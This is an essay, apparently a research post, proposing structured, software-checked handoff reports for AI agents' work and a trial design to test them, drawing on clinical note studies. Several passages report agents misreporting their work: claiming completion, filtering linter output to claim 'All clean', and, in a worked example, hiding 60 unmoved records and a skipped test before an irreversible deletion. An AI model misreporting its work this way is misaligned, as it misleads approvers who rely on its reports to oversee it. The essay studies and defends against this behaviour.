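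*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that writes handoff notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. Fixed rules copied in the laboratory results, vital signs and medications. A version of Llama 2 that the researchers had trained on local notes wrote the patient's history, the possible diagnoses and the plan. Three emergency physicians then rated the system's notes and physician-written notes for 50 patients.

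On a five-point scale for patient safety, the system's notes averaged 4.06 and the physicians' notes 4.50. The raters found incorrect content in 9.6% of cases for the system and 2.0% for the physicians. Omissions were a bigger problem than invented content. In 13 of 150 ratings of the system's notes, the rater judged that missing information could cause a safety event at the second most serious of the five levels, which never happened with the physicians' notes. The raters found five instances of invented content and thought none posed more than a mild risk. The raters had helped design the system, so any bias was more likely to favor it.

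The system's notes scored higher than the physicians', 0.691 to 0.456, on an automated measure of how faithfully each note followed the patient's records. This may be because physicians add things they know but haven't recorded, which would lower their score. A developer who compares agent reports only with the log could similarly penalize a sensible warning about future trouble.

Later studies have found similar errors:

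- In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a model summarized phone calls about patients with heart attacks. Several times it reported that a patient had received a drug when the physician had only considered it or had it ready. Two of the 31 summaries listed events in the wrong order, and omissions were more common than misreported facts.
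- Jalilian (2026), in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, tested a system that listened to simulated handoffs from surgery to intensive care. Its five draft notes contained 18 errors: seven wrong entries, five omissions, three additions and three misplaced items.
- *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians who didn't know which were which rated the model's summaries as less complete but about as correct. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'.

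The first of these models wrote that a patient had received a drug that was only under consideration. An agent makes the same kind of error when it reports a planned test as completed. The model was describing other people's work, so a learned habit of exaggerating its own success doesn't obviously explain the error. This is a small piece of evidence that ordinary summarizing errors cause some of the false claims in agents' reports.

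Jalilian's system also has a form of required field, since the model must enter "N/A" for anything the clinicians didn't discuss. Fixed code then compares the note with a checklist of 38 items and lists those that are blank or marked "N/A." This works only if the model doesn't fill the gap with something invented. In one note, the clinicians had described the blood loss only as "minimal," but the model added a figure of about 50 mL, which the code couldn't detect as invented. Most of the errors, however, came from difficulty with medical terms and speakers' pronunciation, which matters less when the source is a written log.

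Hospitals that use such drafts still rely on people to check them. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at several hospitals in Taiwan. According to Bishop and colleagues, it saved nurses time, but a nurse had to verify each draft. When checking a draft, a nurse can rely partly on having cared for the patient, but an approver has usually seen none of the agent's work.

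### Links from claims to evidence

An approver could check more claims if each one linked to its evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that creates these links while an agent works. It first uses fixed rules to copy the agent's messages, tool calls and results into records. A language model then groups the records into steps and phases of the task, and draws labeled connections between them. The labels can show that a step produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can follow the connections from a claim in the final answer back to the original output.

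In one of two demonstrations, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, that finds the shortest path through a list of required points. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, changed its code and added another test. The agent reported one successful test run in its final message, but LEDGER's graph showed which test covered which behavior. A graph like this could have made it obvious that the only evidence for the plugin in Yang's study was a test with a mock client.

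LEDGER's connections can be wrong or incomplete because a model chooses them. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records visible and call the graph an aid to review, not a source of truth. They report no accuracy measurements or user tests.

Links also help less when the evidence doesn't exist. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) tested an AI system on 2,335 claims from datasets used in fact-checking research. The system's precision was 0.786 when it labeled a claim as supported, but only 0.530 when it labeled evidence as missing, so nearly half of those warnings were wrong. The claims weren't about agents' logs, where missing evidence may be easier to identify. Still, a program that links claims to evidence needs a separate test of how well it recognizes claims with no support.

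### Who should fill in each field

In Hartman's system, fixed rules copied the measurements and a model wrote the history and plan. A similar division would suit agent reports. Software would fill in whatever it could establish from the log or the computer system, and the agent would write the rest. No study appears to have tested this arrangement, and the sorting of fields below is inferred from the evidence on agents and clinical drafts.

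| Entry | Who fills it in | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Files not opened | Software | It needs a list of the files the user meant. |
| Tests not run, or run before the latest edit | Software | It needs a list of the required tests. |
| Processes still running | Software | It can't tell who should check the result. |
| Settings that differ from before the task | Software | It can't tell which changes were meant to be temporary. |
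| When the rollback last ran, and the result | Software | A successful test doesn't guarantee success later. |
| Parts of the request not done | Agent, with a detector as a check | The request may be vague. |
| Assumptions and doubts | Agent | The log may contain no sign of them. |
| Likely trouble, its sign and the response | Agent | Nobody can fully check a prediction in advance. |
| Recommendation | Agent | It depends on judgment as well as facts. |

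Listing unread files is the simplest case. The software in OverclaimBench did this to score the agents, so a developer could run something similar before the approver sees the report. If the agent then claimed a complete review, the approver would see the list just above that claim.

For that to work, the software has to know what the user asked for. A request to "review every file in this folder" gives it a list of items to check, but "make sure the checkout works" doesn't. For the second request, a developer can specify in advance which tests every change to the checkout must pass. If no developer has done so, the agent could propose a list at the start of the task, before it knows which items it will skip, and the approver or the software could later compare the report with that list.

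The software should also copy results in full. In one of Yang's cases, an agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked." It then reported "All clean." The line it kept showed only that the tool had examined 236 files, and a later check found a formatting error. If software had filled in a field with "passed" based on that line, it would have repeated the agent's mistake. Logs can also be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

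The agent should be able to explain the software's entries but not change them. For example, it might add that the 30 unread files are copies of others it has read. If the explanation conflicts with the log, the report should show both. Approvers should also be able to see which entries came from software. Otherwise, the accurate list of files could lead them to trust the agent's opinion beside it more than they should.

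Software-filled entries would help most with misreported observations and with test results from an older version, which together made up about a sixth of the claims that Yang and colleagues classified. They could also expose some overstated success, such as the changes that never reached the pull request. But the software would have found nothing missing when an agent ran every required test and then claimed more than the tests could show. A detector like FaithDetector is better suited to such claims, and the approver could look first at the ones it flags.

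The agent has to supply the entries about its intentions, its doubts and the problems it expects, and software can check these only to a limited extent. If the agent has to record its doubts as they arise, a program can list any that are missing from the final report. This wouldn't reveal doubts the agent never recorded or problems it never noticed.

Contingency plans are even harder to check. Software can confirm that a plan names a warning sign and that the monitoring system measures it, but it can't confirm that the agent has foreseen the most likely trouble. Over many deployments, a developer could compare the plans with what went wrong, much as Fogerty's team did with overnight inquiries at Yale. The results would show how far to trust the agent's next plan, but they would come too late for the deployments in the comparison.

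## A worked agent report and a trial to test it

Several authors have already proposed structured handoffs for AI agents, but none has tested them on people who approve agents' work.

Doug Fullington's essay *Whoever Holds the Context Writes the Note* (August 2026) applies I-PASS most directly. Fullington, an internist, compares closing an agent's session without a note to leaving the hospital without handing off one's patients. He recommends asking the agent for a handoff note after a long session, keeping a running record of decisions, and telling the agent how its earlier work turned out. He has no data on agents and relies on his own experience and hospital research, including the nine-hospital study and a 1994 report that patients had six times the odds of a potentially preventable adverse event under a covering physician.

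Fullington argues that whoever did the work should write the note, because an automated summary would miss too much. But an agent describing its own work may overclaim, and the notes Fullington describes are meant for the agent's next session, not for an approver.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends fixed forms for messages between agents. In its example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would see that the departure airport was blank and ask for it. The framework cites a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent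 systems came from poor coordination between agents, which shows that the problem is common but not that forms solve it.

Two other works cover handoffs to people. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes that when an agent is failing, a second agent should give a person the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for the handoff. This would help when an agent is stuck, but an approver also has to deal with agents that wrongly report success. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that transfer customer conversations from an AI agent to an employee. The products pass on the conversation or a summary of it, but there is no evidence that they check whether the employee has understood it.

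The best experimental evidence comes from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026), although the recipients were AI models. Jeffries studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its search tools returned "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920, although 4,772 matched and the tool had fetched only the first 20. He gave agents either messages like this or messages that stated what was missing.

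With the fuller messages, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 62–100% to 0–20% across three types of omission. AI verifiers accepted prepared false answers in all 90 judgments with the original messages and in none with the fuller ones. For a fourth type, in which agents confused two sets of ID numbers, clearer labels hardly helped. The fuller messages sometimes included instructions as well as facts, so the facts alone may not explain all of the improvement.

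### The same work in two reports

Suppose a chain of garden centers asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The new database accepts 9,940 records and rejects 60 that have no email address. The agent runs 41 tests, which all pass. It skips a 42nd, which compares customers' store credit in the two databases, because it doesn't have the password the test needs. If the approver accepts the work, a script will delete the old database.

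The agent might report:

> The customer database migration is complete. The new database holds 9,940 customer records, and the test run finished with no failures. Customer pages load correctly and about 30% faster than before. The old database is no longer needed. Approving this change will delete it and finish the cleanup.

Both numbers are correct, but an approver who has forgotten the original total won't notice that 60 records are missing. The test run did finish with no failures, because a skipped test doesn't count as a failure. The only wrong claims are that the migration is complete and that nobody needs the old database.

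Here are the same facts in a report with required fields, together with a recommendation borrowed from SBAR.

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | High. Approval permanently deletes the old database and its backups. | Software, from a list of irreversible commands |
| Summary with evidence | The new database has 9,940 of 10,000 customer records (both databases counted at 15:42). Of 42 tests, 41 passed (run at 15:50, after the last change). | Software |
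| Pending items | 60 records not moved, because they have no email address (list attached). | Software; agent gives the reason |
| | Store-credit test not run, because it needs the finance manager's password. She could run it in ten minutes. | Software; agent gives the reason and the owner |
| Uncertainty | The 60 records may be old test accounts or customers who signed up in a shop. The tests compared addresses for only 200 of the moved records. | Agent |
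| Contingency plan | If a customer's account is missing or the credit is wrong, the support team can copy the record from the old database. This is impossible after the deletion. | Agent |
| Recommendation | Start using the new database today. Keep the old one for 30 days, locked against changes, at a cost of $12. | Agent |
| Confirmation | "Switch to the new database, but don't delete the old one yet." | Approver, in their own words |

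An approver who read only the first report would probably approve the deletion as routine cleanup. The second report shows that the deletion would destroy the only copies of 60 records. The deletion would also prevent the store-credit test, which needs both databases.

Keeping the old database costs so little that the approver doesn't have to settle these doubts first. Even with only a 2% chance that anyone will need it, keeping it is worthwhile if losing it would cost more than $600 ($12 / 0.02). So the approver can accept the migration, refuse the deletion, and ask the finance manager to run the test.

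Software can supply the two facts that matter most, the missing records and the skipped test.

### How the form could fail

The agent could enter "none" under pending items, perhaps because it considers the 60 records invalid rather than unfinished. Evidence from *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, suggests that an approver should be more suspicious of "none" than of an admission that work is unfinished. All nine unsupported final reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

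A program that counted the records in both databases would show that "none" was false. But if it only copied the migration tool's message, and that message was "9,940 valid records found, 9,940 moved," it would confirm the agent's mistake. People can be misled in the same way. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed an agent's record that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

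Even an accurate count can miss a flaw. In a real database migration described by Yang and colleagues, the agent had to give every table the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But for tables whose keys were already in the new form, its code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes were there. No test covered this case, so a list of skipped tests would have been empty.

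Boilerplate is another risk. Under "Contingency plan," the agent might write, "Data loss is possible in any migration. Make sure you have a backup." This generic warning is dangerous here because the approver may have a backup that the script is about to delete.

Software might catch some vague entries. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes programs that look for missing or under-specified items in SBAR notes. The best had a macro-F1 of 0.791 on synthetic notes, but it could do worse on real ones.

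Finally, the approver could click "approve" without reading the entries, even if every one is true. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they didn't go through much of an agent's work unless it wasn't working. In the garden centers' case, everything appears to work, since the customer pages load faster than before. Even people whose task is to find faults miss many. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of the eight weaknesses researchers inserted into a manuscript.

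It would be safer not to rely on the form alone for an action as destructive as this deletion. The developer could require separate approval for the deletion, or have software block it until every record has been moved.

### Three versions of the report

A trial could show whether required fields improve approvers' decisions. It would randomly assign approvers to one of three versions of the report:

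- Free text: the agent reports in its usual way.
- Required fields: the agent fills in every field except the confirmation.
- Checked fields: software fills in what it can from the log and the computer system, and a detector compares the agent's other claims with the log.

Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of the format, and comparing the last two would show the effect of checking. This would avoid the problem with the I-PASS bundle, where hospitals introduced all the parts at once. If only the checked fields helped, developers would know that new headings in an agent's instructions weren't enough. The unchecked fields could do harm if a neat form made false claims more convincing.

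*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar experiment. The researchers planted errors in a paper written by an agent and asked machine-learning researchers to find them. One group received the paper and the code, and the other also received saved stages of the agent's work and AI audit agents to help examine them. The second group had both more records and more help, so either could explain a difference between the groups. All approvers in the proposed trial should therefore be able to open the same log.

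The same agent should write both the free text and the fields, working from the same finished task. If the researchers wrote the entries, they would contain no false "none" and no boilerplate, so the format would look better than it is. The researchers should also not correct the agent's mistakes.

The work should include flaws that the fields are designed to reveal, such as skipped tests, and flaws that they will probably miss, such as a bug the agent never noticed. A trial with only the first kind would exaggerate the benefit. The researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as a flaw, because some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants changed their idea of a correct result as the agent worked.

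The trial should use work that is hard to check at a glance. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports a randomized test in which AI judges assessed code changes with no message, with the agent's own final message, or with its message about a different task. The test did not support the idea that an agent's account of its work misleads the judges. But the judges could see the code, so the message may have mattered less to them than it would to an approver who relies on it.

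Each approver should see only one version of the report. Someone who had used the required fields might start looking for pending items in free text too. The researchers should give no feedback until the end of the trial, since feedback may make people more careful.

The researchers could require a random half of the approvers in each group to type the confirmation sentence. If only approvers with required fields had to type it, nobody could tell whether the fields or the typing had helped. Randomizing within each group would test the confirmation without many more participants, provided that its effect is similar for all three versions.

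### What to measure

The main outcome would be the share of flawed work that approvers accept. For the garden centers, an approver who accepted the migration but refused the deletion would count as avoiding the flaw.

The trial must also measure how often approvers refuse sound work, because someone who refused everything would never approve flawed work. Suppose that required fields reduce approvals of flawed work from 20% to 15% but increase refusals of sound work from 5% to 8%. If one report in ten is flawed, then over 100 reports the fields prevent 0.5 flawed approvals and cause 2.7 unnecessary refusals. The fields are worthwhile only if a flawed approval does more than 5.4 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal.

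That calculation leaves out the time approvers spend on each decision, which would be the third outcome.

### How many approvers the trial needs

Let *p*₁ be the share of flawed work that approvers accept with free text and *p*₂ the share with required fields. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at a two-sided significance level of 5%, the number of flawed cases needed in each group is about

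*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. For a fall from 20% to 15%, this gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

This would be enough if each case went to a different approver. But a careless approver will tend to accept many flawed cases and a careful one few, so 20 decisions by one person provide less information than 20 decisions by different people. If each approver sees *m* flawed cases, and the correlation between decisions by the same approver is *r*, the number of cases must be multiplied by

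1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With 20 flawed cases per approver and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 1,755 flawed cases, which requires 88 approvers, and the whole trial needs about 264 approvers.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Flawed cases per approver | Approvers per group if correlation is 0.05 | Approvers per group if correlation is 0.15 |
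|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 131 | 212 |
| 20 | 88 | 174 |
| 40 | 67 | 155 |

Doubling the number of cases each approver reviews reduces the number of approvers needed by less than you might expect, especially if the same approver's decisions are highly correlated. Researchers could estimate this correlation in a small pilot before deciding how many approvers to recruit.

The trial also makes two main comparisons, so it has two chances of a false positive. If the researchers test each at a stricter significance level of 2.5%, they need about 107 approvers per group instead of 88.

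The 20% starting rate may be too low. Participants in the study of approval screens accepted between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests, depending on the screen. If approvers accepted 40% of flawed work with free-text reports, the trial would need about 143 approvers per group to detect a fall to 35%, but only about 34 to detect a fall to 30%. Existing studies are much smaller; the study of approval screens had only 120 decisions on unsafe requests for each screen.

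### Making the trial realistic

Approvers would also need sound work to judge. If each approver read 20 sound reports and the 20 flawed ones, at two minutes each, the trial would take about 80 minutes. But approvers would probably be unusually careful if half the reports were flawed. If only one in ten were flawed, each approver would have to read 200 reports, which would take almost seven hours. The researchers could spread these over several weeks, though some approvers would drop out.

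A company with many users could instead insert one flawed report into each approver's ordinary work and make sure that approving it had no effect. This would take about 900 approvers per group, or 2,700 in all, but the analysis would not have to allow for correlation between decisions by the same approver, and approvers would not see an unusual number of flaws. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, with over 1,000 testers, suggests such a trial is feasible. To measure unnecessary refusals, the company would also have to insert a report on work it knew to be sound.
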